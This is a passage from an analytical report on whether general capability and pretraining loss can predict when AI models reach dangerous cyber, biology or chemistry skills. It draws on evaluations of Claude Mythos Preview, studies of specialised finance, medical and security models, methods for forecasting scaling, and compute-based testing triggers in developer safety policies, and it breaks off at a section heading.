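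A high score is also not the same as uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the gap between models and experts informative but warns that test questions resembling the training data can inflate scores. As with WMDP, a poor result is more informative than a good one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calls a good result highly ambiguous.

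### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports Anthropic's statement that it hadn't trained the model on security tasks, and that the model's skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

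The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model that month and called it a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* adds that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with about 16 for an earlier Claude model.

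In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a previously unsolved range, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. The ranges were small networks that nobody was defending.

On a long task, a small general improvement can produce a large change in outcomes. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and the model got one try at each, it would need 96.3% reliability per step to finish 30% of the time and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Real attempts are less simple because a model can retry, but the calculation suggests how a skill could depend almost entirely on general ability and still appear abruptly.

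The type of general ability also matters, because developers improve coding and autonomous work heavily in post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. AISI notes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of frontier capability. Both versions of Mythos Preview probably came from one pretraining run, in which case their pretraining loss was identical. The difference between their 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts each could easily be luck, since two equally capable versions with nine successes between them would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. However, the result on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more plausible.

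A model with no security training could still learn a great deal about software flaws in ordinary pretraining, because public code, bug reports and patches are full of material about them. Anthropic's account is a developer's explanation of its own model, and no outsider has checked it by retraining Mythos Preview without that material.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. It put the newer version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The trend line covers only cyber scores, so a model could be ahead of the trend just because it was better at everything.

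Epoch AI also found that the advance was uneven. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at developing exploits for known flaws, but it was less clear how much better it was at finding new ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, got one low-severity flaw and four false positives from it. According to a security start-up, even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. A single measure of general ability would have given no reason to expect this split.

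### Learning a narrow skill from broad training

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether a network can learn a hard skill without also learning easier ones. They extended the odd-or-even task that Michaud had used to test the quantization model. Their version had four simple subtasks, each with its own four bits, and a composite subtask that covered all 16 bits.

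When the training data contained all five subtasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples, and most of those took fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite subtask, none of 40 networks learned it within the same limit. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks computed an answer for each group of four bits in their first layer and combined the four answers in the next, instead of computing the result from all 16 bits directly.

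If dangerous skills are built like this, a model can't acquire them without broad competence, and a poor average loss would be some reassurance. It is unclear how far this carries over to real skills. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Even in the toy task, broad training made it possible to learn the composite subtask but didn't determine when a network would learn it, and 13 of the 40 networks with broad training didn't learn it in time.

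*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) covers the opposite case, where subtasks don't build on one another. The network learns each subtask as if it were the only one, so when it learns a rare skill depends on that skill's own frequency, as in the quantization model. Real skills presumably mix the two patterns. But every large language model gets broad training, so two models are more likely to differ in the rare ingredients of a skill than in the common ones.

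### Inferring facts that no document states

General ability could also make up for missing knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact from hints spread across many training documents when none of them contains the fact itself.

In one experiment, researchers gave five famous cities code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another place. These places were all at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained some random error. The researchers then asked what country City 50337 was in, or what people commonly eat there, without including any of the statements in the prompt. The models consistently beat the baseline, which means they had learned during training which real city, such as Paris, the code name stood for.

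In other experiments, models had to infer the bias of a coin from individual flips, or a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tested both. This fits the objection well, since the more capable model was better at inferring what the data left out. It also makes counting hazardous documents a weaker way to measure hazard.

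The inference was unreliable, though, particularly for smaller models and complicated structures. The training was also devoted to that one task and included thousands of statements about each hidden fact. Hints about a hazardous method would be sparser and scattered among unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data, and any hints that remained weren't enough to lift their models clearly above chance on fill-in biology questions.

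### Models that part ways on hazard tests

The filtered and unfiltered models remain the cleanest evidence that dangerous skills are independent of general ability, because they differed only in their training data. Commercial models differ in many ways, but they show some of the same pattern.

SecureBio reports that the GPT-5.5 version that led on VCT scored 53.2% on World Class Biology, a test of 96 questions about very rare expert knowledge, while the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%. This is the expected result if troubleshooting depends on general ability and knowledge of rare facts depends on what was in a model's training data. But the ten-point gap is at most suggestive, because the test is small and GPT-5.2 Pro's score excludes the roughly 16% of questions it refused, which may have been harder.

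The spread in cyber is wider. On CyScenarioBench, which gives credit only for completing an entire task, Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 0% for both Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When Google released Gemini 3, it presented the model as the best on 19 varied benchmarks. But Gemini 3 Pro is older than the Claude models in that list, and the scoring makes differences look larger than they are, because a model that reliably completes most of a task still scores zero.

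### Why a high correlation makes a poor alarm

Even if we accept the correlations at face value, they leave a lot of room for individual models to be more dangerous than their general ability suggests.

Imagine a large population of models whose scores on a hazard test average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. General capability correlates with those scores at 0.875, the biology figure from Ren and colleagues. (Theirs is a rank correlation, but treating it as an ordinary one changes little here.) The standard deviation of the scores around the trend line is then

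15 × √(1 − 0.875²) ≈ 7.3 points

So even this strong correlation removes only about half of the spread. Suppose a score above 70 counts as dangerous, and a developer runs the hazard test only on models whose general capability predicts a score above some trigger. If the scores follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

| Predicted score that triggers a test | Share of all models tested | Share of dangerous models missed |
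|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6% | 48% |
| 63 | 17% | 15% |
| 55 | 34% | 2% |

Testing only the models predicted to cross the danger line would miss nearly half of the dangerous ones, because many models that cross it perform better than predicted. A lower threshold for testing would catch almost all of them but would require testing a third of all models. General capability is therefore a reasonable first filter, the role that Heim and Koessler recommend for compute.

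The example overstates how well average loss would track a dangerous skill, for two reasons. It uses a score built from 12 benchmarks, which measures what models can do more directly than average loss does. It also assumes a wide range of models, while a developer choosing between several strong models has a narrower range. If the models had only a third of the spread in general capability, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would fall from 0.875 to about 0.52.

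The trend might also exist for reasons that may not last. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component explains about half of the variation in benchmark scores, and offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

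Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker component. Claude models score high on it because they are good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern fits Anthropic's priorities. If hazardous knowledge rises with general ability because developers with more compute also collect more scientific text, then models from a developer who collects different text will not follow the trend.

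Some developers filter their training data to weaken a model's dangerous skills, and adding a specialist collection could strengthen them. The correlation from past models can't be used to predict either change. Safeguards can also change scores. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes an index combining several biology tests, on which some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added refusals. The newer models may still have the knowledge, but the measured relationship between their biology scores and general ability has changed.

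### Biology, chemistry and cyber

The objection is most convincing for cyber. Training data contains plenty of code, and a good programmer already knows much of what an attacker needs to know about software. K in the earlier formula is already high for any strong coding model, so improvements in reasoning and persistence directly improve the skill. Removing text about attacks would probably achieve less than removing virology text does, because a model could reconstruct much of the missing material from ordinary programming knowledge.

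Cyber ability depends more on coding than on predicting text in general. Developers choose how much code to include in the training data, so two models with the same average loss can differ in how well they program. Loss on code would be a more relevant measure, though it would still miss whatever post-training adds.

The evidence from biology is more mixed. The VCT results suggest that troubleshooting improves along with general ability, and weak general skills sometimes hold a model back. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents that combine biology with software, SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 version reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. The filtering experiments, and perhaps the World Class Biology scores, suggest that knowledge of obscure facts is independent of general ability.

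A cyberattack can also take place entirely on computers, so a test can resemble a real attack fairly closely. SecureBio points out that in biology, a person has to acquire materials and work within a laboratory's constraints. It therefore expects the risk to grow gradually rather than at one clear threshold, which makes it harder to say what level of general ability should count as a warning.

Evidence on chemistry is thinner. In Ren and colleagues' data, chemistry had the lowest correlation with general capability, at 0.811, but with 26 models, the difference from biology's 0.875 could easily be due to chance. Chemistry, like biology, involves physical work and specialist facts, so its relationship to general capability is probably similar, but this is a guess based on the nature of the subject.

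## Specialised models compared with general ones

The correlations between general ability and hazard scores come mostly from general-purpose models, and they might not hold for a small model trained heavily on one subject. If such a model matched a far larger general model on expert knowledge, a model could be dangerous with little training compute and an unremarkable average loss. If it fell well short, general scale would remain the better guide to hazard.

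Companies and researchers have built specialised language models for finance, medicine and computer security, so there is some evidence either way. (Models trained on biological sequences are a separate case.)

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a finance model from scratch with 50 billion parameters and 569 billion training tokens (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*). Financial text made up 51% of the data, or roughly 290 billion tokens. Training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than a third of Chinchilla's compute.

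Wu and colleagues measured loss on financial documents dated after the training data ended, and BloombergGPT had a lower loss than three open general models on every type of document. The gap was largest for company filings, which are typically PDFs and rarely appear in public training sets. BloombergGPT also beat BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion parameters and over twice the training compute, on all five public finance tests, though only a third of BLOOM's training text was English.

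GPT-4 came out at about the same time as BloombergGPT. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the same five tasks.

| Task | BLOOM | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50 | 51 | 86 |
| Sentiment towards a named target | 53 | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 77 | 82 | 86 |
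| Finding names in financial agreements | 56 | 61 | 57 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 36 | 43 | 76 |

(The last row is accuracy in percent, and the others are F1 scores multiplied by 100.)

GPT-4 outscored BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. One of its biggest leads was on the earnings questions, which take several steps of arithmetic. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but Li, Chan and colleagues suggest that it did better because it was larger. GPT-4 was also post-trained to follow instructions, unlike BloombergGPT. The BloombergGPT scores come from Bloomberg's paper, which used its own test splits, so the two models didn't always answer the same examples.

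Models with much narrower specialisation sometimes beat GPT-4. BERT, an older and far smaller model, scored 95 on the headlines after fine-tuning on that one task. A simple statistical method scored 83 at finding names after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on general data. But on a related set of earnings questions, GPT-4 scored 78% when it wrote out its reasoning, against 69% for a model fine-tuned on the task.

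All five tasks put the relevant text in the prompt, so they test reading and calculation more than recall. GPT-4's better results are therefore weak evidence about which model has memorised more little-known financial facts. Loss on Bloomberg's documents would measure that better, but neither study reports it for GPT-4.

### Medical models and their base models

Continuing to pretrain an open general model on text from one subject takes less compute than training a specialised model from scratch. This also allows a cleaner comparison, because the specialised model and its base have the same size and architecture.

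*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the base models they were built from, using 13 sets of medical questions. Most of the medical models had received further training on research articles or clinical guidelines. The researchers picked the best prompt for each model and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B consistently improved on its base model, and both did fairly poorly.

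The extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), added questions about real clinical notes. On those, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test. The medical models were then ahead by an average of 1.6% on tests of medical knowledge, but not on clinical notes.

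The gains were probably small partly because the base models had already trained on much of the same medical text. If so, these studies provide little evidence about the effect of training a general model on text it has never seen.

The age of the base model also matters. Llama 3 8B, a general model from 2024, has about a ninth of the parameters of Meditron-70B, a medical model from 2023, but beat it on a public medical leaderboard. An advantage from specialisation can disappear with the next generation of general models.

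### Medical recall and clinical reasoning

More recent medical models outperform their base models more reliably, and much of the gain comes from post-training. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a 27-billion-parameter text model that had no extra medical pretraining. Google made it by training its general model, Gemma 3, on a larger model's answers to about 400,000 medical questions, half of them synthetic.

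| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9% | 15.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 87.7% | 25.7% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 93.3% | 54.6% |

MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedXpertQA is harder and depends more on expert clinical reasoning. MedGemma closed 70% of the gap between Gemma 3 and o3 on MedQA, but only 26% on MedXpertQA. o3 is a general model that came out at about the same time as Gemma 3, so it isn't from a later generation, but Google classes it as a large model.

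This result fits the idea that specialisation helps recall more than reasoning, but training on similar questions explains some of it. Google's training questions included more than 9,000 from MedQA and none from MedXpertQA. MedGemma also used extra computation when answering MedQA questions.

*PsychiatryBench* (2025) found a similar split on tests that Google hadn't chosen. MedGemma scored 87.4% on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions, one of the highest results. It scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on sequences of linked questions, while the leading general models, which were newer, reached about 96%. Specialisation also did little for critical reading. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), MedGemma and Gemma 3 got comparable scores on appraising biomedical articles from their full text.

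*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, ran 61 models on medical tests and ranked them by win rate, which is roughly how often a model beats the others. On the tests with definite answers, MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.50, up from 0.46 for Gemma 3. Qwen3 14B, a general reasoning model about half the size, had 0.54, and GPT-5.1, which is newer, had 0.64. So general reasoning training in a smaller model did more for medical scores than MedGemma's medical training did.

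Their open-ended tests, which include advice to patients and diagnostic reasoning, don't fit this pattern. Other language models judged the answers. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.476, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.471. Baichuan-M3, a larger medical model with 235 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.568, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.500 but lower than GPT-5.2's 0.639.

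This is the best evidence here that a specialised model can compete with frontier models on more than factual knowledge. I'm cautious about it because judges may reward the style of answer that medical post-training teaches, and these tests covered only 12 models. But if the gain is real and came from post-training, it couldn't have shown up in the pretraining loss.

### Security models

Security is a harder subject to specialise in because clean text is scarce. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) collected 4 tebibytes of raw material for Cisco and kept about 0.6% of it, or 5.1 billion tokens. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on this text to make Foundation-Sec-8B, then compared it with its base model and a general model from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters.

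| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching known flaws to standard categories | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| CyberMetric (general security questions) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| SecBench (security knowledge and logic) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% |

The small model matched the 70-billion-parameter model at categorising flaws. Its nine-point gain over its base exceeds the variation between trials, though its one-point lead over the large model does not. It came close to the large model on the threat-intelligence questions but did not improve on its base in the two broader tests, where the large model stayed well ahead. It seems to have learned particular catalogues and frameworks from the 5.1 billion tokens rather than security as a whole. Some of the gain might also come from overlap, since the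 training text drew on public databases like those used to build the test.

A developer watching general measures would have missed this improvement on one security task, because Foundation-Sec-8B's score on MMLU, a general benchmark, fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. By the 6ND rule, the extra training took about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.04% of Chinchilla's training compute.

Specialised training doesn't always add knowledge, though. It can make a model look more expert than it is by removing its refusals and giving it a specialist's vocabulary. The same comparison included an earlier family of security models, also built on Llama 3.1 and tuned for offensive work. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, they scored within one point of their base models on all four tests.

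Specialising a stronger general model produced much higher scores. SecGemini, which Google built by adding reasoning and live threat information to Gemini Flash, scored 86.1% at categorising flaws and 86.3% on the threat-intelligence questions. Google reported these scores itself, and because the model can look things up, they don't measure only what it learned in training.

### Mixing in specialist text during pretraining

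Developers trained all of these medical and security models on specialist material after general pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to introduce such material earlier. The study comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in the result.

The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 300 million tokens from one subject. They compared it with models that had the same subject text mixed into pretraining, at 0.1% to 5% of tokens, and then received the same fine-tuning. At 5%, pretraining covered the subject text about 33 times. They did this separately for chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, and ended each fine-tuning run when loss on held-out text from the subject stopped falling.

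Mixtures of 1% to 5% consistently gave a lower domain loss after fine-tuning than fine-tuning alone. The table shows the best results.

| Subject | Reduction in domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |

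These small reductions in loss correspond to large reductions in the pretraining tokens needed to reach the same domain loss. The last column compares each model with early mixing to a general model three times its size that had the same fine-tuning but no specialist text in pretraining. In proofs, the small model outperformed the larger one.

As in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the added text had little effect on general loss, which was comparable at the end of pretraining for the models with and without it. After fine-tuning, the models that had the text mixed in early had also forgotten less of their general knowledge.

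Baek and colleagues think early mixing works because the surrounding general text keeps the model from memorising the specialist text. Fine-tuning lacks this protection, and models began to overfit after about five passes. The improvement in loss also carried over to tests, where scores rose by up to 6 percentage points on a maths benchmark and up to 4 on music theory.

These results may not generalise far. A model with 3 billion parameters is small, so beating it is far from matching a frontier model. Chemistry, the closest of the three subjects to a hazardous domain, benefited least, probably because general web text already covers a lot of it. With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, long pretraining runs repeated the text so often that the benefit shrank or became negative. A collection on a narrow hazardous subject might well be that small.

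### A small actor with a specialist corpus

A specialist corpus could help someone with modest resources build a model that recalls particular facts better than expected from its general scores, as Foundation-Sec-8B did on one task. But scale or general reasoning mattered more on broader security tests and most multi-step medical tasks.

Foundation-Sec-8B also needed little compute only because it started from Llama, which Meta had already pretrained. Counting only the specialised training understates the compute needed to produce an expert model, because most of the model's ability came from that large general run. BloombergGPT is a fairer example of the compute needed to specialise from scratch, as its training took 512 graphics processors about 53 days.

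The earlier formula, in which success is reasoning R times knowledge K, shows why scale still matters. Suppose a corpus raises K from 0.2 to 0.8. A weak model with R at 0.3 would then succeed 24% of the time instead of 6%, while a strong one with R at 0.9 would succeed 72% of the time instead of 18%. These numbers are invented, but Baek and colleagues also found that early mixing helped larger models more. The same specialist text may therefore be most concerning when held by a developer with a large general model.

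Large general models have probably trained on much of the relevant public text, so a small actor gains little by training on it again. A specialised model could still learn facts that far larger models lack if its training text is private or developers have filtered it out of general models' training data. None of these comparisons tested that case with hazardous material, or measured whether a specialised model helped people with a practical task.

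## Forecasting when a model will cross a danger threshold

Small specialised models mostly performed worse than large general ones, so scale is still a useful guide to what a model can do. Developers would like to predict, before an expensive training run, whether the model will cross a capability threshold. They can forecast average loss fairly well, but a capability threshold concerns what people could do with the model, so they also have to predict a test score from the loss.

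### The two-step forecast

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried this on two open OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained 16 much smaller models on the same mix of data, using about 1% of the two large models' compute, and extrapolated from them in two steps.

1. Predict the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, using a formula of the same shape as the Chinchilla law.
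2. Convert that loss into accuracy, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models' results.

The curve in the second step is

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b is the score a model gets by guessing, a is how far the score can rise above that, L₀ is the loss at which it is halfway up, and k sets how steep the rise is.

Bhagia and colleagues mostly used the loss on each test's correct answers to forecast accuracy. Across eight multiple-choice tests, their forecasts missed by about 4 points on average, and four were within 2 points. Forecasts made in a single step from model size and data missed by more than 30 points.

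Average loss on general web text also did well. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, it cut the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4%, though it did worse than task loss on MMLU. This is evidence that average loss can predict ability, at least among models trained on the same data.

The second step was more accurate than the first here, with relative errors of about 3.6% against 5% to 7%, although forecasters often regard it as the weaker step. This is partly because Bhagia and colleagues chose tests and a question format that small models could already partly handle, and left out two tests with noisy results. On WinoGrande, one of the omitted tests, the first step was off by 4.5% and the second by 23.7%.

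### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Pass-or-fail scoring can turn a small change in loss into a large change in score. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.8 succeeds about 1% of the time. If that probability rises to 0.95, the model succeeds 36% of the time, although its loss has fallen by only 0.17 nats per token.

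Small models give little warning of such a rise, because they all score close to what guessing would score. For example, suppose a test has 1,000 questions, guessing scores 25%, a perfect model scores 100%, and k is 10. A small model with a loss of 1.4 would score 26.3% if L₀ is 1.0 and 25.5% if L₀ is 0.9. The test can't distinguish these scores, since its standard error is about 1.4 points. But a larger model with a loss of 0.95 would score 72% if L₀ is 1.0 and 53% if L₀ is 0.9.

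Multiple-choice tests add another problem because the score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong answers. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 2% to 4% while its probability for a wrong one rises from 1% to 5%, its loss on the right answer falls by 0.69 nats, but the model now gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect on five model families and twelve tests. For about 90% of ARC Challenge questions, the correlation between training compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75. When they counted only the probability on the listed options, the correlation was that high for 40% of questions, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. A forecaster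 would therefore also need to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers, which average loss does not measure.

Many tests also have few questions that help reveal the trend. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), performance improved predictably with scale on only some questions, and not on many of the hardest maths problems, where a 12-billion-parameter model scored near zero. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) accounts for each question's difficulty, but its method works best when the questions are varied and informative. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), tests whose scores fluctuate more during training tend to produce larger forecast errors. Tests of dangerous capabilities are likely to have all these problems because they are hard by design and often small (World Class Biology, for example, has 96 questions).

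### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues claimed that they do, and called an ability emergent if models performed at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes multi-step reasoning among the examples in its account of the dispute. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. With smoother measures, such as the probability of each token, they found steady improvement across the same models.

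Du and colleagues then looked at pretraining loss instead of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their finding that models did no better than chance on certain tasks until their loss fell below a particular level, and that this threshold remained even with smoother scoring.

The mirage argument is only partly reassuring for safety. Smoother scoring may make an ability easier to forecast, but an attack fails if any essential step fails, so all-or-nothing scoring often reflects the danger better. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still lists possible sudden changes in capabilities with scale as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models.

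Du and colleagues' result matters more here because it supports using a particular average loss as an alarm, even for a rare skill. This might work when the pretraining data stays the same. According to the review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that, under that condition, pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer. Two developers with different data don't meet the condition, and neither does one developer who adds more science data between models.

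Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more pessimistic. They went back over 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped. Their criterion was a little strict, because they looked for a straight line after a simple transformation and classed a sharp S-shaped rise as irregular. Bhagia and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves with some success.

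Lourie and colleagues' other result is harder to dismiss. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two different collections followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When they measured loss on code, the models from one collection scored better despite a worse loss. On another test, changing the text reversed which collection looked better. So even for ordinary skills, the relationship between loss and score depends on the text used to measure loss.

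### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods skip loss entirely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a direct formula,

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. Their forecasts for twelve tests were off by 2.0 points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They argue that two-step forecasts do worse because an error in the first step carries over into the second.

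Two differences may explain why this result seems to contradict Bhagia and colleagues, whose one-step forecasts failed badly. Krajewski and colleagues used a different formula, and they predicted models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted, while Bhagia and colleagues' two targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. The formula therefore offers little help with an ability that small models don't have at all, the case that matters most for a danger threshold.

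van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with this case by making the test easier. They show a model part of the worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and they vary the amount of help. In the Delphi set of models, scores on GSM8K stay near zero without help until about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The researchers then fit a single curve to compute and help together, and read off its prediction for a large model with no help.

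A forecast based on Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP came within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%, of a model with a thousand times as much compute. An ordinary forecast from the same models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three hard tests, the first method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method.

Whether an error of that size matters depends on how fast the score rises with compute. If the score rises 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, an error of 4.3 points changes the compute predicted to reach the threshold by a factor of 1.6, and an error of 21 points changes it by a factor of 11. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy would cover the smaller error but not the larger one.

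van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that safety teams could use such forecasts to anticipate dangerous capabilities. That seems plausible, but their published tests cover mathematics and general expert knowledge, and the method needs worked solutions, which for a dangerous task would themselves be sensitive. All these forecasts also follow a family of models trained in much the same way. If a developer added a specialist collection only to its largest run, the smaller models would give no sign of it.

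### What post-training adds

Forecasts based on pretraining loss are also limited because developers keep improving the model after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to well-graded attempts. The model can learn to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes without reading any new text on a subject. Without changing the model's parameters, developers can also give it tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and let it reason for longer before it answers.

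In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how much post-training raises scores on six tests, using about 7,000 model versions. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. Models with no post-training were already close to this score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, but well below it on difficult maths and on following instructions.

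The ceiling was fairly stable from one period to the next on four of the six tests, but for maths it kept rising at the same pretraining compute. This fits the earlier split of a skill into reasoning and knowledge. A forecast from pretraining might hold up reasonably well for memorised facts about a hazardous subject, but it would miss later gains in troubleshooting or hacking, even if it used the loss on hazardous text. The study compares models built by many different people, so it can't isolate the effect of post-training, and none of its six tests measures a dangerous skill.

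Extra reasoning can make a large difference to a single model. On prompts intended to cause errors, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra got 16.7% wrong at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at maximum effort, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The effect of tools varies more. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2% because the first figure came from a run with web search. The test has 96 questions, so the difference is about two answers. Search would probably matter more in a long practical task than on exam questions.

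### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

Developers' early safety policies set a schedule for testing rather than trying to forecast the exact point at which a model would become dangerous. The schedule was often defined in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. For example, if a new training method reaches the same loss with half the compute, and a developer also doubles the raw compute, effective compute rises fourfold.

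Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for them at every doubling. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Under the trigger Anthropic adopted in October 2024, it would carry out a full assessment if automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other post-training improvements had accumulated. Testing those domains directly was sensible, since a biology test can detect gains that barely change general loss.

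Anthropic has since moved further from numerical triggers. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a line, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic must now discuss how any new model that is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones affects its latest overall risk assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says these assessments are due every three to six months and argues that the policy now depends on trusting the company. The new wording leaves more to judgement than the fourfold increase did, but a numerical trigger based on general loss, though precise, would have measured the wrong quantity.

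### The record of declared thresholds

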